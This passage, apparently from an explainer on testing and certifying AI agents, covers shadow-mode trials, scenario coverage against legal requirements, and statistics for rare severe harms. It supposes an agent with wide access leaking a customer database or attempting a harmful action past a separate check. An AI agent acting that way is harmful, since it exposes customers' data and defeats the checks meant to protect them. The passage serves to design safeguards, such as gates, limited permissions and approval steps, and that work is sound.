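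An agent can begin in shadow mode, where it processes real cases but its decisions have no effect. Tuan and Sanyal ran an agent this way at a Vietnamese bank. It handled 27 new customers correctly, but it missed two matches on a United Nations sanctions list because a faulty rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Shadow mode exposed the fault before it could lead the bank to open an account for someone under sanctions.

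Shadow mode is less useful for actions that change what happens next. An agent can record that it would have refunded $320, but the log won't show how the customer would have replied.

The number of tests is also a poor measure of what they cover. Ten thousand tests of ordinary refunds would meet the numerical target for L2 but still miss a rule about refunds to minors. Tuan and Sanyal generated 1,800 scenarios for agents in finance, insurance and health care and checked them against 125 legal requirements. Their own method, which starts from a formal description of the industry and its rules, covered 48.3% of the requirements, compared with 33.1% for scenarios based on invented customers.

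The certificate covers only the version of the agent that was tested, so it no longer applies if the shop retrains the agent or switches to a new language model. The gate's cap on refunds still holds after such a change, which is another reason to keep the gate separate from the agent.

### Rare and severe harms

Small trials work for refunds because each mistake costs at most $60, but they provide very little evidence about rare, enormous harms. Suppose that once in 10,000 runs, an agent with wider access to customer records exposes the whole database, at a cost of $1 million. That is an average of $100 per run, yet a trial of 300 runs would miss the problem 97% of the time. If each run saved the shop $5 in staff time, the wider access would be worthwhile only if the leak happened less than once in 200,000 runs. Showing that would take about 600,000 runs without a leak, or 83 years at 600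 runs a month.

A simulator could complete 600,000 runs much sooner, but the result would apply only to the simulator. If the simulator lacked the odd combination of circumstances that causes the leak, more runs would not reveal the leak.

Using two safeguards can reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose 300 tests show that the agent attempts the harmful action in less than 1% of runs, and another 300 show that a separate check misses less than 1% of such attempts. If the two fail independently, the harm happens in less than one run in 10,000, and the shop has established this with 600 tests instead of 30,000. But an unusual case that confuses the agent may well confuse the check too, especially if both use the same language model. If the check failed whenever the agent did, the harm could again happen in up to 1% of runs.

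Reducing the size of a harm is often easier than measuring how rarely it happens. The shop can give the agent access to one customer's record at a time, so that a leak exposes one person instead of everyone. It can keep backups that the agent has no permission to delete, and delay large payments for a day so that staff can cancel them. Once the worst outcome is small enough to accept, a trial of a few hundred cases can be enough to decide whether to grant the permission. If the developer can't limit the damage, a trial without incidents is a poor reason to remove the approval step.
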